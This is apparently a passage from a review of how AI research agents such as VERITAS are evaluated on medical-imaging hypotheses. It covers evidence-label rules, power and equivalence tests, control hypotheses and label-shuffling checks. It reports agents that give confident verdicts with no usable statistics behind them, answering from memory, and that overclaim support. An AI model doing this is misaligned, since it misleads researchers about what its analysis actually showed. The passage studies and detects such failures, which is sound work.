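Small cohorts also distort significant results. With 30 patients per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.52 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of more than 2.5.

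### The four labels

VERITAS computes its evidence label with this rule:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | p < 0.05 and the effect is in the direction the hypothesis claims |
| REFUTED | p < 0.05 and the effect is in the opposite direction, or p ≥ 0.05 and power is at least 0.80 |
| UNDERPOWERED | p ≥ 0.05 and power is below 0.80 |
| INVALID | The hypothesis is untestable, or the run produced no usable statistics |

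The rule calculates power at the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), the smallest effect that would matter. Someone has to set the SESOI before seeing the result. The label REFUTED is based on the reasoning that a study with at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would probably have found it if it existed.

Power does not affect the conclusion when the result is significant. The rule also can't return SUPPORTED for a hypothesis of no difference, such as "these two scanners give the same volumes", because SUPPORTED requires a significant difference.

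### Calculating power

For two groups of n₁ and n₂ patients and a SESOI of d₀, the evaluation software first calculates

λ = d₀ × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

This is roughly where the test statistic would centre if the true effect were exactly d₀, and power is the chance that it then crosses the significance threshold in either direction:

| Patients | SESOI | λ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | d = 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.48 |
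| 30 and 30 | d = 0.8 | 3.10 | 0.86 |
| 13 and 86 | d = 0.5 | 1.68 | 0.38 |

The codeletion comparison has 99 patients but less power than the comparison of 60 heart patients, because the smaller group, those with the codeletion, limits its precision. Two groups of 23 would give about the same power. Even with an unlimited number of patients without the codeletion, power would rise only to about 0.44.

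In survival studies, power depends on the number of deaths, D, and the shares of patients in the two groups, p₁ and p₂:

λ = log(HR₀) × √(D × p₁ × p₂)

HR₀ is the SESOI expressed as a hazard ratio. The power values Stoffl and colleagues list for their benchmark don't always follow this formula. One hypothesis compares survival between 28 grade 4 patients with an IDH mutation and 367 without one. With 228 deaths and a SESOI of 1.5, the formula gives a power of 0.35, but the paper lists 0.72. The two-group formula gives 0.72 at d = 0.5, so the listed value probably comes from the wrong formula.

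The IDH label isn't affected, because that result was significant. Another hypothesis, that patients with more than 10 mL of enhancing tumour die sooner, has a non-significant reference result and a listed power above 0.99, so its label is REFUTED. The survival formula gives a power of at most 0.86 however the patients are split between the two groups, and below 0.80 if either group has less than about 30% of them. The most common label in the GPT-5.2 runs was UNDERPOWERED, which counted as an error even though the agents' statistics may have been correct.

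### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

Stoffl and colleagues recomputed the reference labels for all 64 hypotheses with three sets of SESOIs:

| Setting | Group differences | Correlations | UNDERPOWERED | REFUTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | d = 0.2 | r = 0.2 | 13 | 14 |
| Standard | d = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | 8 | 19 |
| Loose | d = 0.8 | r = 0.4 | 4 | 23 |

The other 37 labels (32 SUPPORTED and 5 INVALID) never change, because their conditions don't include the SESOI. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the choice of SESOI has a limited effect. This is true across the whole benchmark, but nine of the 27 hypotheses labelled REFUTED or UNDERPOWERED change label between the strict and loose settings. A user who gets either of these labels therefore needs to know which SESOI was used.

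The benchmark sets the effect size separately for each hypothesis. All the two-group heart comparisons use d = 0.8, which gives a power of 0.86 for two groups of 30. With d = 0.5, none of their non-significant results could count as REFUTED. For these comparisons, REFUTED therefore means at most that there is no large effect.

A SESOI is easier to judge in the units of the measurement. In the ejection-fraction run, the pooled standard deviation was about 6.9 percentage points, so d = 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 points and d = 0.8 to 5.5. A cardiologist can say whether a difference of four points would matter, but probably not whether d = 0.6 would. The raw difference that a given d represents also depends on measurement error. If bad masks raise the standard deviation of a volume from 10 mL to 12 mL, a SESOI of d = 0.5 grows from 5 mL to 6 mL, even though nobody chose a larger threshold.

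Tomek and colleagues suggest identifying the smallest result that would change clinical practice. Patients' reports can sometimes provide it. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a threshold of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for back pain, the point at which patients report feeling slightly better instead of the same.

When no such basis exists, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough patients to detect. This can work for the equivalence tests he recommends, but it would break the VERITAS rule. If an agent set the SESOI at the effect that gave 80% power, every study would be adequately powered by construction. The rule would never return UNDERPOWERED, and even the comparison with 13 patients could refute a hypothesis, at a SESOI of about d = 0.84.

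### What an equivalence test adds

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter, meaning one at least as large as the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +SESOI or more and one against an effect of −SESOI or less. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter in either direction. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −SESOI and +SESOI gives the same decision. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that the interval has to be 90% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end.

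Stoffl and colleagues name Lakens, Scheel and Isager's *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (2018) as the direct precursor of their labels. Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary test gives four outcomes:

- different from zero, and possibly large enough to matter;
- different from zero, but too small to matter;
- not clearly different from zero, and too small to matter;
- inconclusive.

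VERITAS has four labels too, but it replaces the equivalence test with the power condition, and the two can disagree badly.

In a hypothetical study with 64 patients per group and a SESOI of d = 0.5, the observed effect is d = 0.33 in the predicted direction. The standard error is √(2/64), or 0.177, so the test statistic is 1.87 and p is about 0.06. Power at d = 0.5 is 0.80. The label is therefore REFUTED, but it is more reasonable to conclude that the study didn't settle the question. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.68, which includes 0.5, and the estimate is closer to 0.5 than to zero. A one-sided test of the same prediction would be significant, with p at about 0.03.

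The rule can also mislabel good evidence for a negligible effect. With 50 patients per group and an observed d of 0.02, the 90% interval runs from −0.31 to 0.35, which rules out an effect of 0.5. Power is only 0.70, so the rule labels the result UNDERPOWERED.

In very large cohorts, even negligible effects can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people per group, which is possible in UK Biobank, an observed d of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.01 and a p-value of 0.003. The result is labeled SUPPORTED, although its whole confidence interval is far below even the strict SESOI of 0.2.

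The table compares these cases with the MGMT survival run from the planning section:

| Result | SESOI | 95% interval | 90% interval | VERITAS label | Conclusion from the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.33, 64 per group | 0.5 | −0.02 to 0.68 | 0.04 to 0.62 | REFUTED | Inconclusive |
| d = 0.02, 50 per group | 0.5 | −0.38 to 0.42 | −0.31 to 0.35 | UNDERPOWERED | Too small to matter |
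| d = 0.03, 20,000 per group | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | SUPPORTED | Real, but too small to matter |
| MGMT hazard ratio 0.71 | 0.67 (1/1.5) | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0.56 to 0.91 | SUPPORTED | Real, but possibly below the SESOI |

Concluding that an effect is large enough to matter requires an interval that lies entirely beyond the SESOI. Statisticians call this a minimum-effect test. The ejection-fraction result passes, since its interval of 39 to 46 percentage points is far beyond the SESOI of 5.5. *REACT to NHST* (2023) bases a similar rule on a single confidence interval. An interval entirely inside the negligible range supports "no meaningful effect", one entirely outside it supports a meaningful effect, and one that overlaps the boundary is inconclusive.

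An interval rule is as mechanical as the VERITAS rule and needs only numbers that a complete results file already contains. It doesn't require many more patients than an ordinary test. Lakens calculates that an equivalence test with bounds of d = 0.5 needs 70 patients per group for 80% power if the true effect is zero, compared with 64 for an ordinary test to detect d = 0.5. With bounds of d = 0.8 it needs 28 per group, so the heart dataset is large enough to rule out large effects. Ruling out small effects (d = 0.2) takes 429 per group.

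### Objections to power calculated after the fact

Statisticians have long warned against calculating power after the results are in. The best-known example is "observed power", which is calculated by treating the observed effect as the true one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that, for a given test, observed power is just the p-value in another form. Observed power is about 0.5 when p is 0.05, and in ordinary tests it falls as p rises, so a non-significant result always seems to come from an underpowered study.

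Stoffl and colleagues answer that VERITAS doesn't calculate power from the observed effect. Its evaluation software uses the number of patients actually analysed and the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), which was fixed for each hypothesis in the benchmark file. This answers the objection to observed power. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) also cites a warning against extending that objection to every power analysis done after data collection.

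However, Hoenig and Heisey, whom the VERITAS paper cites on this point, also reject the method VERITAS uses for REFUTED. This method, which they call the "power approach", declares an effect negligible when the result is non-significant and power to detect some important effect size is high. In their example, a study estimates a mean of 2 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01. Power to detect a true mean of 4 is 0.974, so by the power approach a mean of 4 is very unlikely. Yet 4 is inside the confidence interval, so the data haven't ruled it out.

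Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined this approach for the US Food and Drug Administration, where non-significance plus a power of 0.80 was once a standard way to show that two versions of a drug reach the blood in equal amounts. In one of his examples, where any difference under 20 units is acceptable, an observed difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes as equivalent. The same difference with a standard error of 2 fails because it is statistically significant, even though the more precise estimate is stronger evidence that the true difference is under 20.

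The error rate is also higher than it looks. If the true effect equals the SESOI and power is exactly 0.80, one study in five will miss the effect, and VERITAS will label the hypothesis REFUTED. An equivalence test would wrongly call that effect negligible at most 5% of the time. Regulators now use the interval method. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio between the two drugs must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

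Power at the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is still useful for planning, and a value of 0.38 is a good reason to be concerned about a design. But once there is an estimate with an interval, power adds nothing to the interpretation, because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

### Hiding the label from the agents

Hiding the computed label from the agents prevents them from copying it into their verdict, so a tester can compare the two and find verdicts that the statistics don't justify. Stoffl and colleagues call a "yes" verdict without a SUPPORTED label an overclaim. With GPT-5.2, the overclaim rate was 20.0%, but the rate of "yes" verdicts with a non-significant or missing p-value was 0.4%. Most overclaims therefore probably came from results files that were unusable for other reasons, and few from agents misreading a p-value.

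The separation is only partial, because the agents' instructions contain almost the same rule. Under those instructions, agents should answer "yes" if p is below 0.05 and the direction is right, and "inconclusive" only if the result is non-significant and the planning phase found power below 0.80. Some agreement is guaranteed when both sides apply nearly the same rule to the same numbers.

The instructions also guarantee some disagreement between verdicts and labels. The planning phase always calculates power at d = 0.5 for group comparisons, while the evaluation software uses the SESOI of each hypothesis. For 30 patients against 30, the agents see a power of 0.48 and the software uses 0.86. A non-significant result should then lead to an "inconclusive" verdict and a REFUTED label, even if there is no mistake. This happened with the hypothesis that patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy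 have a smaller left ventricle at end-diastole than normal controls, where the most common verdict was "inconclusive" and the most common label was REFUTED with both GPT-5.2 and the local models. Using one SESOI for both calculations would remove this disagreement without revealing the label to the agents, and would make the accuracy scores in the next section easier to interpret.

### Errors that the label inherits

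A fixed rule always gives the same label for the same p-value, direction, sample sizes and SESOI, however confidently an agent words its conclusion. A reader can recompute the label from these inputs.

A published rule also lets readers catch mistakes in how results are described. When the local models tested the ejection-fraction hypothesis 100 times, five runs were labeled UNDERPOWERED, which Stoffl and colleagues attribute to minor differences in estimated power. That explanation conflicts with their own rule, under which power is irrelevant when p is below 0.05, and the typical p-value in these runs was around 10⁻²⁹. Either those five runs had no significant result or the software doesn't follow the published rule.

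The rule can't detect errors in the numbers it receives. It would return SUPPORTED for the false 1.2 mL difference between scanners if the hypothesis predicted that direction. The rule also doesn't account for how many tests the agent ran before this one.

In the IDH case, the four runs that adjusted for tumour grade were labelled REFUTED. The power formula for regression uses only the number of patients and predictors, so the heavy overlap between IDH status and grade did not lower the calculated power. If a difference of 30% would matter, an interval rule would have labelled the result inconclusive, because the 90% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 43% lower to 33% higher. But that result would still have been about the grade-adjusted question instead of the one in the hypothesis.

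## Testing the agents on hypotheses with known answers

An evidence label is reliable only if the statistics behind it are correct. A tester can measure how often a pipeline gets its statistics and verdicts right by giving it control hypotheses, whose answers are known in advance, and counting the errors. The VERITAS benchmark contains 64 control hypotheses, half about the 150 heart patients in ACDC and half about the 501 glioma patients in UCSF-PDGM. Stoffl and colleagues had the agents test each one ten times.

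### Five kinds of control

The first four rows of the table give the share of correct verdicts among the runs that reached a verdict. The last row gives the share of runs labeled INVALID.

| Kind of hypothesis | Number | Example | Correct response | GPT-5.2 | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to be true | 37 | Patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a lower ejection fraction than controls | Usually yes | 84.0% | 72.0% |
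| Reversed | 12 | The same patients have a higher ejection fraction than controls | No | 58.9% | 80.2% |
| Null | 4 | The number of frames in a heart scan rises with body weight | No | 94.6% | 63.3% |
| Underpowered | 6 | Height is correlated with ejection fraction among 30 patients | Inconclusive | 98.1% | 54.0% |
| Unanswerable | 5 | Patients with thickened hearts have a larger left atrium | Stop | 100% | 74.0% |

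Each kind of hypothesis reveals a different fault in a pipeline. Reversed hypotheses show whether it confirms every hypothesis, or counts a significant difference in either direction as support. Null hypotheses show whether it finds effects in noise. Underpowered ones show whether it treats a small study's failure to find an effect as proof that there is none.

Stoffl and colleagues got the reference answers by running a standard test for each hypothesis on the reference masks and patient records, and a domain expert checked the results. A verdict therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the result of the chosen test on this dataset.

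The GPT-5.2 agents did worst on the reversed hypotheses. When asked whether patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction, they most often answered "inconclusive", although these patients' ejection fraction is over 40 percentage points lower. Stoffl and colleagues call this hedging, but a one-sided test could also explain it. If an agent tests only for a higher ejection fraction, the p-value is close to 1. Because the planning phase and the evaluation software calculate power differently, the verdict should then be "inconclusive" and the label REFUTED. These were the most common verdict and label.

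The benchmark has only four null hypotheses, too few to estimate the false positive rate well. Running each one ten times doesn't help much, since the patients and their chance differences are the same every time. A pipeline that wrongly found an effect for half of all null hypotheses would still have about a 6% chance of getting all four right.

### Five simpler systems

Stoffl and colleagues also tested five single-model baselines. The table shows how often the most common answer over ten runs was right for the 59 testable hypotheses.

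| System | Verdict, GPT-5.2 | Label, GPT-5.2 | Verdict, local | Label, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads group averages, writes no code | 55.9% | none | 55.9% | none |
| Writes one script for a ready-made table of measurements | 69.5% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| Writes one script that also loads the masks | 76.3% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Does the same, with up to three rounds of revision | 74.6% | 64.4% | 66.1% | 52.5% |
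| Does the same, following VERITAS's instructions for each phase | 61.0% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| VERITAS | 81.4% | 76.3% | 71.2% | 67.8% |

VERITAS has the best score in every column, but its lead in verdicts with GPT-5.2 is small, with 48 of the 59 hypotheses right against 45 for the best baseline. The baseline with three rounds of revision got more individual verdicts right than VERITAS on the heart data (96.6% against 78.9%) but far fewer on the glioma data (53.9% against 83.2%).

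The verdict scores also leave out VERITAS runs that failed before reaching a verdict. Counting those runs as wrong lowers the share of correct verdicts with GPT-5.2 from 81.0% to 75.6%, slightly below the 76.6% of the revision baseline, which always produces an answer. With the local models, the share falls from 71.4% to 58.8%, compared with 66.0% for the revision baseline.

Stoffl and colleagues credit discussion between agents for the 20-point gap between VERITAS and the single GPT-5.2 model that followed the same phase instructions. But the single model scored higher without those instructions, so some of the gap may come from instructions that suit a team but hinder a model working alone.

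### What guessing would score

A program that answered "yes" to every hypothesis without opening the data would be right about 58% of the time, because 34 of the 59 testable hypotheses are labeled SUPPORTED in the paper's table of results. Reading group averages without writing code was no more accurate.

On the glioma hypotheses alone, always answering yes would score 60%. Among the systems run with GPT-5.2, only VERITAS scored clearly above this, and the local version of VERITAS scored 49.0%. When Stoffl and colleagues replaced all the local models with smaller 8-billion-parameter models, the share of correct glioma verdicts rose to 64.7%, but the share of correct labels fell from 36.7% to 4.7%. The smaller models' verdicts had almost no usable statistics behind them. Verdict accuracy is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the score for always answering yes.

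### Right verdicts without usable statistics

The gap between verdict accuracy and label accuracy is widest for the five hypotheses that need a model with covariates. On these, the single-model baselines got up to 92% of verdicts right but no labels. The correct verdict for all five is yes, so a program that always output yes would have scored 100% on verdicts.

The five hypotheses are also close to textbook knowledge. One is that older patients with grade 4 glioma die sooner, even after adjusting for MGMT status and surgery. A language model trained on the medical literature can answer this correctly even if its script crashes.

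Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the baselines were guessing without valid statistical backing. That is likely for many runs, but the zero doesn't prove it, because some analyses may have been sound but badly saved, as with VERITAS.

VERITAS did slightly better here. The GPT-5.2 version got the label right in 8 of 50 runs. Most of those 8 probably came from the one hypothesis of the five that doesn't involve survival, since it was the only one whose most common label was right.

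### When the textbook and the dataset disagree

A hypothesis is most informative when a textbook would favour it and the dataset doesn't support it. A model that answers from memory will say yes, and a model that analyses the data should not. The benchmark contains five such cases, apparently by accident, since Stoffl and colleagues had planned them as true hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Most common verdict, GPT-5.2 | Most common verdict, local models |
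|---|---|---|
| Patients with thickened hearts have a smaller left ventricle when full | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Grade 4 tumours have a higher necrotic (dead) fraction than grade 2 | No | No |
| Grade 4 tumours have a higher fraction of swelling than grade 2 | No | No |
| More than 10 mL of enhancing tumour shortens survival | No | No |
| A higher necrotic fraction shortens survival | No | Inconclusive |

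Neither team's most common verdict was "yes" for any of the five hypotheses. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the agents' verdicts depend on the data.

A correct "no" is weaker evidence than it looks, because a faulty analysis often finds nothing and so also leads to "no". The GPT-5.2 agents answered "no" to two hypotheses about IDH status and tumour volumes for which the reference analysis found an effect. The labels help separate sound analyses from faulty ones. For the GPT-5.2 version, the most common label was REFUTED for the first three hypotheses in the table, which suggests a real analysis. For the last two it was UNDERPOWERED and INVALID.

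The same check would show how much the baselines rely on memory. Stoffl and colleagues left the baselines' answers to individual hypotheses out of the paper to save space, but they include the raw runs in their code release.

A dataset can also contradict a textbook for reasons unrelated to biology. Dead tissue is a defining feature of grade 4 tumours, yet its measured share of the tumour is no higher in grade 4 than in grade 2. Tumour masks often put dead tissue and non-enhancing tumour under one label, and grade 2 tumours are mostly non-enhancing. If these masks do this, the "necrotic fraction" of a grade 2 tumour includes a lot of living tumour.

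### Two reference labels in doubt

The necrotic-fraction comparison has the label SUPPORTED in the paper's table of results but REFUTED in its list of hypotheses. The hypothesis that grade 4 patients with an IDH mutation live longer also has the label SUPPORTED in the table, but in the discussion Stoffl and colleagues use it as an example of a result that needs the label UNDERPOWERED. Both labels can't be correct, because UNDERPOWERED is only for non-significant results.

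The agents' own statistics suggest that the table is right about the IDH mutation and the list is right about the necrotic fraction. The GPT-5.2 version most often found a significant survival benefit for the mutation and no higher necrotic fraction in grade 4. Correcting only the necrotic fraction label would reduce the table's SUPPORTED labels from 34 to 33. The paper's separate count is 32, so at least one more mistake remains.

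Each hypothesis accounts for 1.7 percentage points of majority accuracy. The errors can't change the general pattern, but they could affect VERITAS's lead over the best baseline, which is only three hypotheses.

### A hundred hypotheses about dementia

*Agentic AI for automated hypothesis testing in Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* (Saichandran, Elzokm and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from Boston University on a much larger cohort of 48,876 participants. Their records came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which collects data from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. ChatGPT proposed hypotheses from the dementia literature, and the researchers selected 100 after checking them against the original publications. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that was far behind the best models of the time.

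On average over repeated runs, the system verified 42.0 of the 100 hypotheses, found no significant evidence for 16.6 and classified 41.4 as untestable. The last number is surprisingly high, because the researchers had chosen hypotheses that matched the variables in NACC. Either they included too many hypotheses that those variables could not test, or the agents often failed to find variables that were there.

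The agents tested the 42 verified hypotheses on spreadsheets, not scans. Saichandran and colleagues describe the 750 variables as demographics, medical history, laboratory results, medications, cognitive tests and functional assessments. Imaging influenced which visit was used for each person, but their list doesn't include it. NACC holds scans for a minority of its participants. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* explains that imaging there depends on availability and on each site's protocol, and uses a NACC cohort of 3,410 people.

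As a negative control, Saichandran and colleagues gave the system 100 medical hypotheses unrelated to dementia. It classified 85.2% as untestable, verified 7.6% and found no significant evidence for 7.2%. The roughly 15% that it tested is not a failure rate, and it doesn't imply that about 15% of the 42 verified hypotheses are false. The system classified hypotheses as untestable because the data were missing, not because it judged them false. Some of the hypotheses it did test are true, such as the claim that obesity increases the risk of sleep apnoea, and verifying those is not an error.

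The control therefore measures whether the agents notice missing variables, and leaves the false-positive rate unknown. If all the controls had been false, the false-positive rate would have been about half, because the system verified about half of those it tested. A better control would keep the testable dementia hypotheses but shuffle the outcome among participants. With about 59 testable hypotheses and a 5% threshold, a sound system should then find about three significant associations by chance.

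The published example shows that "verified" can mean little in a cohort of this size. The agents used chi-square tests, unadjusted for age or anything else, to test the hypothesis that alcohol raises the risk of dementia. They reported p-values below 0.0001 and a Cramér's V of 0.040 to 0.049. Cramér's V runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and with 48,876 people any value above about 0.009 is significant. The critic agent approved the direction of the effect, although Cramér's V has no sign and so can't show whether drinkers had more dementia or less.

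When an analysis finds nothing, the system can also try other variables or methods, which raises the chance of a false positive. *DeepQuest* (2026), a newer agent for Alzheimer's cohorts, puts more weight on planning. It requires a hypothesis to match the target population, the length of follow-up and the control of confounders, as well as the available variables.

### Existing studies as the answer key

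Published findings can also serve as known answers. *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (Dobbins et al., 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce five highly cited Alzheimer's papers. The agents reproduced 25 of 35 key findings (71%). The study used NACC's basic clinical records and left out the imaging module. It dates from May 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

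The ten failures aren't necessarily the agents' mistakes. NACC updates its data regularly, so a later download can contain different participants from those in the original paper. The original paper could also be wrong. The successes could overstate the agents' ability, since a famous paper's results may have been in a model's training data.

An unpublished analysis avoids the memory problem. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a table of blood test and amyloid PET results for 325 people. Amyloid PET is a scan that measures a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Like the human analysts who had already worked on the same cohort, the agent found that a form of the protein tau, measured in blood, was the best single predictor of a positive scan.

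That agreement came from the last of ten runs. In earlier runs, the agent read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people without a PET result as having a negative scan. It also counted duplicate records as separate people and used a threshold from the literature instead of the study's own. Roberts and colleagues fixed each problem by changing the prompt or cleaning the data. The final match is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new cohort, where nobody would know what to fix. The list of errors is more useful, because each one would have produced a complete and plausible report.

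### Shuffling the group labels

A tester can also create a known answer from any dataset by randomly shuffling the diagnoses among the patients. This removes any real link between diagnosis and measurement, so an agent that still reports one is wrong.

Here is a small invented example with eight ejection fractions, where D stands for dilated cardiomyopathy and N for normal:

| Ejection fraction | 12% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 55% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
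|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | D | D | D | D | N | N | N | N |
| Shuffled label | D | N | N | D | N | D | D | N |

With the real labels, the averages are 18.5% and 61.25%, a difference of almost 43 points. With the shuffled labels, they are 40% and 39.75%. There are 70 ways to give four of the eight patients a D, and only two produce a difference as large as the real one in either direction. This permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, without assuming the data follow a particular distribution.

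In the full ACDC comparison, with 30 patients per group, randomly shuffling patients between the groups would produce a difference of less than 12 points about 95% of the time. The real difference was 42.6 points.

The tester gives the agent the shuffled records and the original hypothesis without mentioning the shuffling. The textbook answer is still yes, but the data no longer support it. If the hypothesis names a direction, a sound analysis with a two-sided threshold of 0.05 should support it in about one of every 40 shuffles. Three or more yes verdicts in 20 shuffles would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

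The saved p-values then help find the cause. If the agent says yes despite a p-value of 0.6, it is probably answering from memory. If the p-values are small too often, the fault is in the analysis. For example, the script might be reading the diagnoses from an old copy of the file.

With scan data, the tester should shuffle only the diagnoses and keep each patient's measurements together. If every column is shuffled separately, one patient's end-diastolic volume of 120 mL could end up next to another's end-systolic volume of 200 mL. The resulting ejection fraction of −67% is impossible and would reveal the shuffling. In a public dataset, the tester should also replace the patient numbers, because a model may have learned from its training data that patient001 in ACDC has dilated cardiomyopathy.

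An agent that never finds anything would pass every one of these tests. The tester can catch such an agent by planting an effect in the shuffled data. If the tester adds 17 points to the ejection fraction of everyone whose shuffled label is N, a sound analysis of the ACDC groups should detect the difference about 80% of the time.

Two studies outside imaging have also used scrambled or simulated data to check AI-generated findings. Roberts and colleagues had OpenScientist re-examine its own hypotheses about a blood cancer on a scrambled gene-expression dataset, and it rejected them. *When AI Does Science* (2025) used null simulations to check a radiation biology correlation proposed by KOSMOS, another AI research system.

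### Sanity checks on eleven datasets

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) turned shuffling into a general procedure. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, which has since been superseded, on eleven data tables, none from imaging. Each table came with a yes-or-no question, which the agent answered with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

For each question, the agent analysed the real data 100 times and data with every column shuffled 100 times. Each run also included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst:

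- extra columns unrelated to the question;
- generic column names such as "feature1";
- column names swapped with each other, with the descriptions left as they were;
- a statement that the answer is probably yes;
- a statement that the answer is probably no.

Rewolinski and colleagues then apply two checks. The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data:

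overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the smoothed distributions of the two sets of scores. An overlap of 0 means the agent's answers to real and shuffled data are completely different, and 1 means they are the same. The check fails if the overlap is 0.2 or more.

Before using the checks on real questions, Rewolinski and colleagues built outcomes in which the other variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation and the rest was noise. As the signal grew, the agent's scores generally moved further from its scores on shuffled data. The scores fell as the signal grew for two datasets, where the question asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

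Five of the eleven real datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The other, about California schools, passed the Yes check with an average score of 55.8 but failed the Overlap check at 0.28. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 20, so if they were roughly normally distributed, nearly four in ten single runs would have scored below 50.

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that in six of the eleven datasets, a single run may reach a positive conclusion that isn't well supported. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was no, so the danger is that a user runs it once and gets a yes. Only the schools dataset had an average answer of yes that the checks called into question, and its result depends on a cutoff of 0.2 that Rewolinski and colleagues chose. Swapping column names is also a harsh test, because it makes the table contradict its own description, which might make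 a careful human hesitate too.

An imaging team could use a smaller version of this test, since 200 runs per question take a lot of computation when each run includes segmentation. Shuffling changes only the records, so the team can segment the scans once and reuse the masks.

### What shuffling misses

Shuffling can show whether an agent finds effects that aren't in the data, but not whether the effects in the data come from the disease. In the earlier scanner example, a biased scanner used mostly for patients created a false difference of 1.2 mL. Ordinary shuffling spreads the scanner evenly across both groups, which removes the false difference. The agent passes the test because it correctly finds no difference in the shuffled data, but it still reports the 1.2 mL difference in the real data.

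The tester can fix this by shuffling the diagnoses separately within each scanner. Of the 200 people on the biased scanner, a random 160 still get the label "patient" and the other 40 get "control". On the other scanner the numbers are reversed. This shuffle removes any link between the disease and the volume but keeps the link between the scanner and the diagnosis. An agent that compares the two groups directly will now find a significant difference in about 85 of 100 shuffles, compared with about 5 of 100 for an agent that adjusts for the scanner.

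This works only for influences that the dataset records. For example, the tester can't shuffle within scanners if nobody noted which scanner was used for each person.

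## Whether repeated runs agree

Control hypotheses and shuffled data require a tester who already knows the right answer. A researcher with a new question doesn't have one, but can still repeat the analysis and see whether the result changes. There are three ways to do this, and agreement means something different in each:

| What the researcher repeats | What agreement shows | What it can miss |
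|---|---|---|
| Running the saved code | The reported numbers came from this code and these data | Any mistake in the code |
| Running the agent again from the hypothesis | The result doesn't depend on chance differences between runs | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Giving the question to a different agent | The result doesn't depend on one model's habits | Mistakes both models make, and faults in the data or masks they share |

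VERITAS is the only AI system in this section that worked from scans. The other AI studies used surveys, administrative records, stock prices and similar tabular data.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that it is much easier to repeat an analysis with the code than without it. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, the agents matched every coefficient, apart from a misprint in the published table. With only the written methods, they matched about 1% exactly, although Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

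Many of the mismatches came from choices that were missing from the published paper. In one survey year, for example, the income column contained 999,996 for people who gave no answer. The original code handled this, but an agent working from the paper had to guess. Such guesses changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 people between runs.

### Two hypotheses, a hundred runs each

Stoffl and colleagues measured how much VERITAS varies between runs by testing two hypotheses 100 times each with the local models. The hypotheses came from the ejection-fraction comparison and the survival analysis of the MGMT mark in grade 4 glioma, adjusted for age and extent of surgery.

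| | Ejection fraction | MGMT and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 95 | 68 |
| Correct verdicts, among runs that gave one | 100% | 37.7% |
| Correct evidence labels | 95% | 20% |
| Median p-value | 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.050 |
| Middle half of the p-values | 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.034 to 0.70 |
| Middle half of the effect sizes | −6.26 to −1.00 | 0.71 to 1.24 |

The ejection-fraction runs all reached the same verdict, but they did not all use the same test. A p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ with an effect size of −1.00 is what a Mann-Whitney test gives when all 30 patients in one group have lower values than all 30 in the other. At least a quarter of the completed runs therefore seem to have used this test instead of a t-test. The choice did not change the verdict here because the effect is so large, but it could if the effect were borderline.

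On the survival hypothesis, "yes" was the correct verdict and also the most common one, but only 26 of the 100 runs reached it. About 43 others concluded "no" or "inconclusive". The patients were the same in every run, so all of this variation came from the agents. A confidence interval covers only chance differences between patients, so someone who read a single run would see no sign of the variation between runs. If the saved effect sizes are all hazard ratios, the middle half of them range from a 29% lower death rate in patients with the mark to a 24% higher one.

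Stoffl and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the extra coding steps a survival model needs. A stronger model might not narrow this spread, since on hypotheses with covariates GPT-5.2 produced even fewer correct evidence labels than the local models.

However, near-perfect agreement on ejection fraction doesn't validate the masks, because all 100 runs used the same segmentation network. If the network drew a boundary in the wrong place, every run would have the same error.

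### Turning down the randomness

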